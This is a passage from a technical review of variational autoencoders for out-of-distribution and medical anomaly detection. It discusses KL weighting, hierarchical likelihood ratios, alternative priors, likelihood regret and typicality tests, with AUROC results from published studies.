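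The Sparse VAE changes the encoder's distribution so that a latent variable with mean $\mu$ has variance $\alpha\mu^2$, where the model learns one value of $\alpha$ for each latent variable. Senellart and colleagues start with $\log\alpha=-3$, so the standard deviation is about 22% of the mean. The rate is lower when $\alpha$ is larger, so a variable that contributes little to the reconstruction becomes so noisy that the decoder learns to ignore it. The noise also grows with the code's distance from zero. The decoder therefore learns to produce healthy scans from codes somewhat beyond the usual range, which should help when a lesion moves the code in that direction. This model had the lowest error on lesioned scans at both severities and the highest average precision on severe lesions.

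None of this carried over to actual patients. Senellart and colleagues scored scans from 50 healthy people and 50 people with Alzheimer's disease by averaging the absolute standardised differences over each scan. Every model had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.81, and none was significantly better than the others. With so few people, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04, but all the models scored the same scans and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.004, so there is little sign of a benefit. Averaging over the whole brain may hide an improvement in locating lesions, but nobody can check that on these patients without expert markings of the diseased regions.

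The study supports a trade-off between reconstruction and detection for simulated lesions, but it provides no direct evidence about likelihood. Its score is a standardised reconstruction residual with no rate term, and the paper does not report ELBOs, likelihood AUROCs or overlap coefficients.

### Why the best models barely separated the codes

Senellart and colleagues trained the β = 10 model with 30 random seeds. The standard deviation of average precision was 3.3 points, as large as the gain from raising β from 1 to 10. For the Sparse VAE, it was 2.0 points.

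To find out why the seeds differed, they fitted one multivariate Gaussian to the codes of healthy test scans and another to the codes of scans with mild simulated lesions. They compared the two using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the codes in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. This distance was at least ten times that between two groups of healthy scans. The more a model separated normal and abnormal codes, the worse it reconstructed healthy tissue. The fitted Gaussians are rough, because the healthy test set has only 50 scans, fewer than the number of latent variables.

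A residual-based detector works best when the encoder gives a scan with a lesion the same code as the healthy version of that scan. The decoder then outputs a healthy brain, and the lesion remains in the residual. If the lesion changes the code, the decoder may reproduce the lesion or alter other parts of the brain.

A detector that relies on the rate, by contrast, works only if a lesion changes the rate. If a lesioned scan has the same code as its healthy version, with the same uncertainty, the two have the same rate and the AUROC is 0.5. Choosing β to improve residuals could therefore make the rate less useful, and vice versa. A likelihood score adds distortion and rate, so the outcome depends on which of them changes more. The brain scan results thus give no reason to expect better detection from the driving detectors, which use the rates of selected latent variables.

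### When worse reconstruction stops helping

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that an autoencoder's ideal code holds all the information about the normal part of an image and none about the lesion. A wider code can also store information about the lesion, and a narrower one loses normal detail. Detection should therefore be best at an intermediate width, so better reconstruction can either help or harm it.

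They tested this with ordinary autoencoders, which have a code but no rate, by changing the number of values in the code. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of anomaly detectors for medical images, extends the test to more datasets. All the scores are reconstruction errors, and the table gives their AUROC.

| Dataset | 128 values | 32 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (chest X-rays) | 0.605 | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.729 | 0.665 |
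| Brain Tumor (MRI) | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.708 | 0.366 |
| LAG (photographs of the retina) | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.833 | 0.684 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.678 | 0.610 |
| Camelyon16 (tissue samples) | 0.301 | 0.346 | 0.368 | 0.345 | 0.339 |

For chest X-rays, narrowing the code from 128 values to 4 raised the AUROC by 0.124, and narrowing it further lowered the AUROC. MRI slices, which vary more from one healthy person to the next, needed about 32 values. With a code of a single value, images with tumours had *lower* errors than healthy ones in most pairs.

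The skin images follow neither pattern, since wider codes were slightly better throughout. *MedIAnomaly* suggests this is because their anomalies are whole images of another category, not normal images with something added. A wider code would then improve reconstruction of the normal images more than of the anomalies. The tissue samples also contain anomalies of this kind, but reconstruction error failed on them at every code size, so those results cannot confirm the explanation.

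In experiments with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the OOD images are also of a different kind from the training images. SVHN's house numbers aren't defective versions of CIFAR-10 images, so the decoder has no "healthy version" to restore. The argument for narrow codes therefore doesn't apply in the same form. Indeed, Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed SVHN images very well through a code of 100 latent variables.

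### Choosing β without OOD examples

Without OOD examples, designers must choose β using ID data or stand-ins for OOD data. The most obvious rule is to pick the model with the lowest reconstruction error, but this favours a low β and many latent variables. Among the brain scan models, it would select β = 1, which had the lowest average precision. Choosing the model with the lowest weighted loss has the same flaw as in the driving experiments, because the loss contains β.

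A held-out likelihood estimate without β is a fairer criterion for fit, if it is computed with the same precautions as in the sweep proposed earlier. With a Gaussian decoder, one can also keep β = 1 and let the model learn the variance, which removes one arbitrary choice. However, neither approach is designed to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution scores.

Another option is to limit the loss of fit and use the heaviest penalty within that limit. For the brain scans, allowing the error on healthy scans to rise by 5% would select β = 10, with an average precision of 51% on mild lesions, and allowing 10% would select β = 30, with 53%. Senellart and colleagues set the initial noise of their Sparse VAE similarly, taking the highest value that kept the error on healthy scans close to that of the model with β = 10. But they had chosen β = 10 as a compromise after seeing how well the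 models detected simulated lesions, so their procedure still relied partly on anomalies. The rule also assumes that a heavier penalty helps, which the experiments on likelihood scores do not support.

Stand-ins for OOD data, such as simulated defects or a class left out of the training set, can test that assumption. The result may depend on which stand-in is used. In the linear VAE, a light penalty made data that varied too much easier to detect, while a heavy one slightly improved the poor detection of plain data. It is therefore better to use several kinds of stand-in, and the final test should use kinds that were not used to choose the penalty.

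### How tuning on known OOD data inflates results

In many experiments, researchers choose settings by their performance on labelled anomalies. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), for example, adopts β = 1 because its AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.872 at β = 0.1 and 0.489 at β = 0. The paper describes detection as improving steadily with β, but these three results don't cover values above 1, and its other plots show similar performance for 0.5, 1 and 2. The comparison is a good reason to keep some penalty in that application, but it doesn't show that the same value would suit another kind of anomaly.

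Part of the inflation comes from chance variation between training runs. Suppose β has no effect on AUROC, but AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. If an experimenter trains one network at each of ten values of β and reports the best result, the reported AUROC will be about 0.046 too high on average. That gain would disappear if the experimenter retrained at the chosen β.

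The rest comes from fitting the detector to one kind of anomaly, and more runs do not correct it. Cai and colleagues used results on the test anomalies to choose their autoencoder's code size separately for each dataset, then compared it with other methods. On RSNA, this raised the AUROC from 0.675, with the default code size of 16 values, to 0.729. The best competing method, which kept the default size, reached 0.696, so the autoencoder scored higher only because of the tuning.

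*MedIAnomaly* sets aside no validation set for choosing models, on the grounds that abnormal images are unavailable during training. Its measurements also show that a size tuned on one kind of anomaly can perform worse than the default on another. The best size for chest X-rays, 4 values, gives an AUROC of 0.708 on brain tumours, compared with 0.859 for the default. The best size for brain tumours, 32 values, gives 0.628 on the chest X-rays, compared with 0.675 for the default.

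## Weighting latent layers and changing the prior

The rate of an ordinary VAE is a sum over its latent variables, and the KL weight β multiplies every term by the same number, so no single β can penalise detail without also penalising content. Raising β removes the information that reduces distortion least per nat, which may well be the content. For example, encoding an image's class may reduce distortion less per nat than encoding brightness and texture, which can reduce it across thousands of pixels.

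Researchers have tried to get around this by arranging the latent variables in layers, so that a score or training objective can treat each layer differently, and by changing the prior that the rate pulls the codes towards.

### How layers divide detail and content

A hierarchical VAE has $L$ latent vectors, $z_1,\dots,z_L$. To generate an image, it draws the top vector $z_L$ from a standard Gaussian, draws each lower vector from a distribution that depends on the one above it, and decodes the bottom vector $z_1$ into pixels. In the simplest design, the encoder works in the opposite direction, from the image to $z_1$ and then up to $z_L$.

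The layers usually get smaller towards the top. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained a three-layer model on Fashion-MNIST with 1,568 numbers in the bottom layer, 16 in the middle and 8 at the top. The bottom layer forms a grid over the image and can store plenty of local detail, while the 24 numbers above it can hold only a summary. Most of the total rate comes from the bottom layer, so an unusual code at the top hardly changes the ELBO.

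To see what each layer holds, Havtorn and colleagues encoded an image, kept only the upper layers, and let the model fill in the lower ones. With a model trained on faces, a man's sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more of the lower layers came from the model. The Fashion-MNIST model reconstructed digits well when the encoder supplied every layer, but the digits looked more like clothes as the encoder supplied fewer of the lower layers.

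### The partial bound

*BIVA* (Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2019) used such reconstructions to define a score. For a chosen $k$, the encoder infers only the layers above $k$ from the image. The model then draws layers 1 to $k$ from its conditional prior, $p(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})$, which depends on the image only through the upper layers.

With two layers and $k=1$, the derivation follows that of the ELBO. The likelihood is an average over both layers, and multiplying and dividing by $q(z_2\mid x)$ gives

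$$\log p(x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{q(z_2\mid x)\,p(z_1\mid z_2)}\!\left[\frac{p(x\mid z_1)\,p(z_2)}{q(z_2\mid x)}\right].$$

Moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound, as before. For any number of layers, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}\mid x)}\right].$$

Setting $k=0$ recovers the ELBO. For larger $k$, the lower layers have no rate, because the model draws them from the same distribution that the rate would compare them with. Distortion rises, however, because the decoder has to reconstruct the image from details that the model generated rather than inferred from the image. These details should at least be plausible if the upper layers represent the image well, but the distortion should be very high if they represent a digit as some kind of shoe.

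Maaløe and colleagues trained a 15-layer BIVA (Bidirectional-Inference Variational Autoencoder) on CIFAR-10. The table gives average bits per dimension, so lower values mean a higher bound.

| $k$ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN minus CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.12 | 2.28 | −0.84 |
| 9 | 20.93 | 26.76 | +5.83 |
| 11 | 35.34 | 58.82 | +23.48 |
| 13 | 79.36 | 121.04 | +41.68 |

The ELBO shows the usual reversal, but the order has changed by $k=9$. Maaløe and colleagues draw the same conclusion about CelebA, but their table of bounds lists only CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Havtorn and colleagues trained a ten-layer BIVA in which the order changed between $k=1$ and $k=2$. CIFAR-10 averaged 8.74 and SVHN 6.62 at $k=1$, and they averaged 19.7 and 25.1 at $k=2$.

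These bounds are extremely loose because a decoder that expects precise details gives tiny probabilities to pixels that don't match them. By $k=9$ the bounds are far worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform distribution over pixel values. The partial bound is therefore useless as an estimate of the likelihood, and only its ranking of images matters.

A large gap between the averages does not guarantee good detection either. For a smaller hierarchical model by Havtorn and colleagues, the averages at $k=2$ were 54.3 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 64.0 for SVHN, a gap of 9.7, yet the AUROC was only 0.693. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would imply a standard deviation of about 14 bits per dimension. Discarding the lower layers puts the averages in the expected order, but it also spreads out the scores, and Havtorn and colleagues found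 that the two distributions always overlapped.

On Fashion-MNIST, BIVA showed no reversal to begin with. Its ELBO averaged about −94 nats for clothes and −129 for digits, whereas the model of Havtorn and colleagues averaged about −228 for clothes and −172 for digits. How the images were prepared may explain part of this disagreement. Both teams used black-and-white images, but Havtorn and colleagues redrew the pixels at random during training, while Maaløe and colleagues used one fixed version of each image. Random redrawing makes grey areas unpredictable, and clothes contain more grey than digits do. If Maaløe and colleagues produced their fixed version with a brightness cut-off, that would have removed most of the noise in the clothes and much of the digits' likelihood advantage.

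### The hierarchical likelihood ratio

Havtorn and colleagues improved on the partial bound by subtracting it from the full one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

A high value suggests an OOD input. Each bound equals the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the distribution that supplies the latent variables to the exact posterior. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\log p(x)$:

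$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The score also has a simple form in terms of distortion and rate. Let $D^{>k}$ be the distortion with invented lower layers. If the encoder supplies the same upper-layer codes in both bounds, their rate cancels as well, which leaves

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}=D^{>k}-D-R_{\le k}.$$

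This is the reduction in distortion from inferring the details from the image, minus the rate needed to encode them. For the Fashion-MNIST model and $k=1$, it averages about 44 bits per image for clothes and 223 for digits. Digits have the higher likelihood, but the upper layers predict their details much less well.

The table gives AUROCs for several of the pairs that Havtorn and colleagues tested with their smaller models, using 1,000 importance samples. They inverted the Omniglot characters and the SmallNORB photographs of toys because the originals are mostly white and so too easy to tell from images of clothes.

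| ID / OOD | Full bound | Partial bound, $k=2$ | Likelihood ratio | $k$ in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.268 | 0.712 | 0.986 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST / KMNIST | 0.690 | 0.844 | 0.974 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST / Omniglot, inverted | 0.261 | 0.557 | 0.954 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST / SmallNORB, inverted | 0.965 | 0.981 | 0.941 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.083 | 0.693 | 0.811 | 2 |
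| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.746 | 0.939 | 1 |

Their main table gives 0.533 instead of 0.712 for the partial bound on MNIST, probably a misprint, since the other measures in the row are identical in both tables and this bound is described in the text as the best of the partial ones. With a single sample, the ratio's AUROC for MNIST was 0.964. For SVHN, replacing the smaller model with BIVA raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.891.

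The ratio corrects every reversal in the table without changing the training. An AUROC of 0.986 means the overlap coefficient is at most 0.17, whatever the shape of the distributions, and an AUROC of 0.891 means it is at most 0.47. The ratio did slightly worse than the likelihood where the likelihood already worked. Havtorn and colleagues expect the ratio to fail when ID and OOD images differ mainly in low-level statistics. They describe a complementary bound that infers the lower layers and draws the upper ones from the prior, but leave testing it to future work.

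The choice of $k$ is a more serious difficulty. At $k=1$, the ratio of the smaller CIFAR-10 model averages about 14.1 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 7.6 for SVHN, which again reverses the expected order. Cancelling $\log p(x)$ does not remove every effect of image complexity, because a detailed photograph loses more likelihood than a plain one when the model generates its details. At $k=2$, the averages are 50.6 for CIFAR-10 and 61.4 for SVHN, which is the expected order.

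Havtorn and colleagues report each result at the $k$ with the highest AUROC on that OOD dataset, so their figures benefit from tuning on known OOD data. For practical use, they suggest computing the ratio at every $k$ and flagging an image if any value is unusual for ID data. The published AUROCs do not measure how well this rule works. With two values of $k$ and a 5% false alarm rate at each, it would flag up to 10% of ID images.

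### When the upper layers collapse

The ratio depends on upper layers that describe the image, and these layers are prone to posterior collapse. If the lower layers can reconstruct the image on their own, information at the top only adds to the rate. Maaløe and colleagues saw this collapse in an earlier hierarchical model, a 15-layer Ladder VAE, which used only its lowest seven layers on CIFAR-10. Connecting each layer directly to all the layers above it kept every layer active and improved the ELBO from 3.60 to 3.41 bits per dimension. BIVA also splits each layer below the top into two parts, one computed on the encoder's upward pass and the other on its downward pass, and its ELBO was 3.12.

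Li, Wang and colleagues explain why collapse weakens detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*. If the encoder approximates the posterior well, the ratio is close to the divergence between the lower-layer codes predicted by the upper layers and those inferred by the encoder. Collapsed upper layers predict the same codes for every image. In a five-layer model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the reconstructions from the top two layers were almost the same for garments and digits. The predictions are then wrong for both kinds of image, so both get high ratios.

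They change the training objective to prevent this. The ordinary ELBO contains one reconstruction, with all layers inferred from the image. Their "informative" objective averages $L$ reconstructions, with fewer and fewer inferred layers:

$$-\frac1L\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}D^{>k}-\sum_{l=1}^{L}R_l .$$

The upper layers now have to help reconstruct the image even when the encoder does not supply the lower ones. The formula contains no explicit layer weights, but it effectively weights the layers differently. The inferred bottom layer enters only one of the $L$ reconstructions, so an extra nat there improves the objective only if it reduces that reconstruction's distortion by more than $L$ nats. An extra nat in the top layer can improve all $L$ reconstructions, so it only needs to reduce their average distortion by more than one nat. In a three-layer model, this is roughly like a KL weight of 3 on the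 bottom layer and 1 on the top.

Li and colleagues also replace the fixed $k$ in the score with a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_{\mathrm{ada}}=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}w_k\,\big(\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}-\mathrm{LLR}^{>k-1}\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{\log p(x\mid z_{>k})}{\log p(x\mid z_{>k-1})}.$$

If every weight were 1, the sum would reduce to the ratio at the highest $k$. The weights emphasise the layer where the reconstruction suddenly gets worse. For example, log-probabilities of −80, −100 and −300 at $k=0$, 1 and 2 give weights of 1.25 and 3.

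With the informative three-layer model, the adaptive score had an AUROC of 0.970 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.926 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The best fixed $k$ reached 0.975 and 0.930, but the wrong $k$ gave 0.684 on CIFAR-10. The adaptive score therefore performs nearly as well as the best fixed $k$ and removes the need to choose $k$, which designers could not tune without OOD data.

Li and colleagues tested the change in training by comparing three-layer models using the same adaptive score. The basic model in the table has the same network structure as the informative one.

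| ID / OOD | Basic hierarchical VAE | BIVA | Informative VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / KMNIST | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Fashion-MNIST / NotMNIST | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10 / Places365 (scenes) | 0.401 | 0.601 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10 / Flower102 (flowers) | 0.452 | 0.619 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 / LFWPeople (faces) | 0.425 | 0.752 | 0.830 |

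The new objective raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.41 over the basic model. This is fairly direct evidence that training can improve separation, although the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The scores for scenes and flowers still overlap heavily with those for CIFAR-10.

Using the likelihood score, the informative model had an AUROC of 0.553 for MNIST and 0.499 for SVHN, compared with 0.268 and 0.083 for the three-layer models of Havtorn and colleagues. If the two implementations are comparable, the new objective removed the reversal without producing any separation. However, the layer sizes and the number of importance samples may differ, which could account for some of the change. The comparison tables list only detection measures, so they do not show how much the objective worsens the fit to the data.

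### Per-layer weights, warm-up and minimum rates

One could also weight the penalty on each layer separately by training on $-D-\sum_l\beta_lR_l$. A high $\beta_1$ would discourage detail in the bottom layer, and a low $\beta_L$ would penalize content in the top layer only lightly. Like a single β other than 1, permanent weights cannot improve the best ELBO on the training data.

Warm-up reduces the weight on the rate temporarily. Training starts with little or no weight on the rate and raises it gradually to 1, so that the upper layers can become useful before the full penalty applies. A minimum-rate rule, known as "free bits", replaces each $R_l$ in the objective with $\max(R_l,\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 2 nats, a layer with a rate of 0.5 nats can use another 1.5 nats without increasing the penalty, and collapsing the layer would not reduce it.

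Havtorn and colleagues used both rules in their smaller models. They phased in the rate over the first 200 passes through the training data. They also kept 2 nats per layer free during those passes, then phased out that allowance over the next 200. Training lasted 2,000 passes, so the objective was the ordinary ELBO for the last 1,600. The rules could therefore affect the final model only by influencing which solution training reached.

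Maaløe and colleagues also allowed 2 free nats per layer, and for black-and-white images they then fine-tuned the model without the allowance. On MNIST, fine-tuning improved the ELBO from −81.20 to −80.47 nats, but it improved the estimate with 1,000 importance samples only from −78.67 to −78.59. The allowance had therefore mostly loosened the bound and hardly harmed the model's fit.

Neither team compared detection with and without these rules. Li and colleagues argue that warm-up does not really cure collapse, but they don't test its effect on separation either. Their informative objective comes closest to a test of layer weights, but it also changes the reconstruction term. Isolating the effect of the weights would require training the same hierarchy with several sets of $\beta_l$ and scoring every trained model with the same unweighted likelihood and the same likelihood ratio.

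### A prior with separate clusters

The rate measures divergence from the prior, so changing the prior changes which codes are expensive. A standard Gaussian has a single peak, while a dataset such as Fashion-MNIST has distinct clusters of trousers, shoes and bags. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replace the Gaussian with a mixture of $K$ separate components:

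$$p(z)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(z).$$

They fix the components before training and assign each training image to one of them, using class labels or a clustering algorithm. During training, the rate compares an image's code only with that image's component. At test time, the score uses the whole mixture.

Their main argument is that a continuous, invertible mapping cannot split one connected region into two, so a model with a single-peaked prior has to leave a region of fairly high density between separate clusters of data, where OOD inputs may fall. They show this with a small flow trained on two clusters in the plane. With a standard Gaussian prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for ID points and −4.87 for OOD points between the clusters. With a two-component prior, the OOD average fell to −40.11. A VAE is not an invertible mapping, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

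They also adapt the curvature formula of Nalisnick and colleagues. With a mixture, an image's score depends on its squared distance from the average image of the nearest component rather than from the average of the whole dataset, so plain images close to the overall average no longer have an automatic advantage.

For the main experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on only two classes of Fashion-MNIST, trousers and sneakers. The components were unit-variance Gaussians, centred at +75 and −75 along one latent axis for the VAE and at +50 and −50 for Glow. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST, so higher values are better for detection.

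| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | Standard Gaussian | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only | Standard Gaussian | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only | Standard Gaussian | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two components | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The mixture prior lowered the likelihood of digits by more than 1,100 nats in both models, and histograms show digits scoring lower than clothes. Simpler training data cannot explain this, because models trained on a single class still gave digits much higher likelihoods.

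The large distance between the components helps to explain the result. A code halfway between them is 75 standard deviations from either centre, which lowers its log-density by about 2,800 nats. In the VAE of Xiao and colleagues, digits had an advantage of 724 nats over clothes, so a milder prior could easily leave digits ahead. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Gaussian components had to be very far apart, but that components with thinner tails worked at shorter distances. The log-density of their thinner-tailed alternative falls with the fourth power of the distance, so a code 10 standard deviations from the centre loses about 1,140 nats instead of 50.

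They report that the distance between components had relatively little effect on the likelihood of held-out clothes. This is plausible because the score of an ID code close to its own centre drops by only $\log K$ nats, or 0.69 nats for two components, when the whole mixture replaces the single component.

However, the method depends on compact, well-separated clusters. With four classes of clothing, the reversal became weaker but did not disappear. Kamoi and Kobayashi found even a single class of CIFAR-10 too varied, so they trained on one cluster of images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered the likelihood of SVHN, but only slightly for Glow. They conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex datasets.

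### Tilted and energy-based priors

An exponentially tilted Gaussian needs no clusters or labels. It multiplies the standard Gaussian density by a factor that grows with the length of the code:

$$p(z)=\frac{1}{Z_\tau}\,e^{\tau\lVert z\rVert}\,\frac{e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{m/2}},$$

where $m$ is the number of latent variables, $\tau$ is positive and the constant $Z_\tau$ makes the density integrate to one. Completing the square shows that the log-density equals a constant minus $\tfrac12(\lVert z\rVert-\tau)^2$, so it is highest on a sphere of radius $\tau$.

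Tilting a Gaussian prior brings the length at which its density peaks close to the most common length of its samples. With ten latent variables, the density of an untilted Gaussian peaks at length 0, while the most common sample length is 3. When the prior is tilted with $\tau=25$, the density peaks at length 25 and the most common sample length is 25.4.

The tilted prior should help with plain OOD images, whose codes were shorter than those of ID images in the linear VAE, because it gives short codes a low density, while a standard Gaussian gives them a high one. At $\tau=25$, the log density of a code at the origin is about 312 nats lower than that of a code on the sphere. That would not be enough to offset an advantage of 724 nats. Offsetting it would require a $\tau$ of about 38, even if every digit had its code at the origin.

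These figures are calculated from the density alone. Training on clothes does not determine where the encoder puts digits, and any digit whose code lies on the sphere gets no penalty. The effect on ID likelihood also depends on how the encoder and decoder adapt to the new prior.

An energy-based prior learns its shape from the data. It multiplies a simple density $p_0$, usually a standard Gaussian, by the exponential of a neural network's output:

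$$p(z)=\frac{e^{f(z)}\,p_0(z)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int e^{f(z)}\,p_0(z)\,dz .$$

Maximum-likelihood training raises $f$ at the codes of training images and lowers it at samples from the current prior. The density therefore falls in regions that the prior covers but the training codes do not, and OOD inputs with codes in those regions should score lower. $Z$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking.

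A flexible prior should improve the fit to ID data because it can move closer to the overall distribution of codes. A mismatch between the prior and that distribution caused most of the ELBO loss in the MNIST model that Alemi and colleagues trained with β = 0.1, so a flexible prior could greatly reduce the loss that comes with a light penalty.

A better fit in the latent space does not guarantee separation. Choi and colleagues' VAE had a flexible learned prior but still tended to assign higher likelihoods to digits than to clothes. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument also applies to latent codes. If the codes of OOD images concentrate in a dense part of the prior, their average log-density can exceed that of ID codes even when the prior matches the distribution of ID codes perfectly.

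## Reducing overlap by changing the score

The hierarchical likelihood ratio corrected reversals without retraining, so a trained model can contain information about novelty that its likelihood doesn't reflect. Several other methods also compute a different score without changing the model.

### Likelihood regret

A VAE's encoder produces a code in a single pass, with weights that work well on average for the training images. On an unfamiliar image it may miss the best code, even if the decoder could reconstruct the image well from that code. Likelihood regret, the score that Xiao and colleagues included in their β sweep, measures what the miss costs. It keeps the decoder fixed, searches for the Gaussian $q$ that gives this one image the highest ELBO, and subtracts the ELBO under the encoder's own distribution:

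$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_q\,\mathrm{ELBO}(x;q)-\mathrm{ELBO}(x;q_\phi).$$

A high value suggests an OOD input. As in the hierarchical ratio, the log-likelihood cancels:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big)-\min_q \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

Plain images therefore have no automatic advantage. If the exact posterior of one latent variable has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the encoder gets the spread right but places the mean 0.3 away, the regret is 4.5 nats. In a likelihood, a difference that small would be negligible next to the 724 nats by which digits outscore clothes.

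Xiao and colleagues update the encoder's weights for 100 steps on the single image, or update the mean and variance directly for 300 steps. They then compare importance-weighted estimates, rather than ELBOs, from before and after the update. With enough samples, both estimates would approach the same log-likelihood and the regret would shrink to zero, so the method relies on using too few samples for the estimates to converge.

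| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Regret, encoder refitted | Regret, code refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Fashion-MNIST / KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.842 |

An AUROC of 0.988 means the overlap coefficient is at most 0.16, whatever the shape of the distributions. On LSUN, the overlap would still be about 0.72 if both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results on LSUN and CelebA to textures that resemble those of CIFAR-10.

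The refitting must be restricted to the encoder. Refitting the decoder as well reduced the AUROC to 0.124 for MNIST and to 0.001 for random noise, because a refitted decoder can overfit any single image, in-distribution or not.

They report that the computation takes just under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one likelihood estimate. That figure almost certainly excludes the two likelihood estimates the method also needs, so the total is probably closer to 0.9 seconds. At that speed, scoring 10,000 images one at a time would take two and a half hours.

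### Typicality tests

Regret depends on an encoder, but any model with a likelihood allows a typicality test, which treats unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. The version by Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of $M$ images and compares its average with the training average:

$$\hat\epsilon=\Big|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\Big|,\qquad \hat H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n).$$

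The second sum runs over the $N$ training images. The threshold is the 99th percentile of $\hat\epsilon$ over 50 batches of the same size drawn from held-out ID images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at $M=2$ and all of them at $M=10$, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Detection is harder with single images. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.870 for this pair at $M=1$, which is still much higher than the likelihood's 0.064.

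The test fails when OOD likelihoods lie in the middle of the ID range. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, under a Glow model trained on CelebA, $\hat\epsilon$ was smaller for the whole CIFAR-10 set than for the CelebA test set, so no threshold could reject CIFAR-10 and keep CelebA. The typicality score can even rank OOD images as more typical than ID images. For example, if both sets of log-likelihoods are normal with the same mean, but the OOD standard deviation is half the ID standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.30.

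### Correcting for complexity and decoder noise

A different remedy estimates how plain each image is and removes that from the score. Serrà and colleagues compress the image with an ordinary file format such as PNG and subtract the compressed size $c(x)$, in bits per dimension:

$$S(x)=\mathrm{BPD}(x)-c(x).$$

High values of this score suggest that an input is OOD. A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so the score compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. An image of a house number that both models encode in few bits no longer appears in-distribution.

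With the VAE of Xiao and colleagues, the PNG version raised the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 to 0.912, but the AUROC for random noise fell from 1 to 0.032. The average likelihoods explain the drop. The VAE gives noise 5.98 bits per dimension, and no compressor can store noise in fewer than 8 on average, so its average $S$ is at most −2.02. CIFAR-10 averages 4.12 bits under the VAE, so its average $S$ would be lower than −2.02 only if its PNG files took more than 6.14 bits per dimension. With Glow, which gives noise 9.38 bits, the PNG files would only have to take more than 2.67.

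The compressor matters as well. For a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.946 with PNG and 0.553 with JPEG 2000.

With a Bernoulli decoder, even a perfectly predicted grey pixel adds to the distortion, and one can correct this bias without a compressor. A de-biased likelihood subtracts the lowest distortion that any prediction could achieve:

$$D(x)-\sum_i h(x_i),\qquad h(x)=-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x).$$

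With the correction, the 200 mid-grey pixels in the earlier example contribute nothing instead of 139 nats, while the 60 badly predicted white pixels still contribute 138. This removes an advantage of digits over clothes that is unrelated to how well the model reconstructs them.

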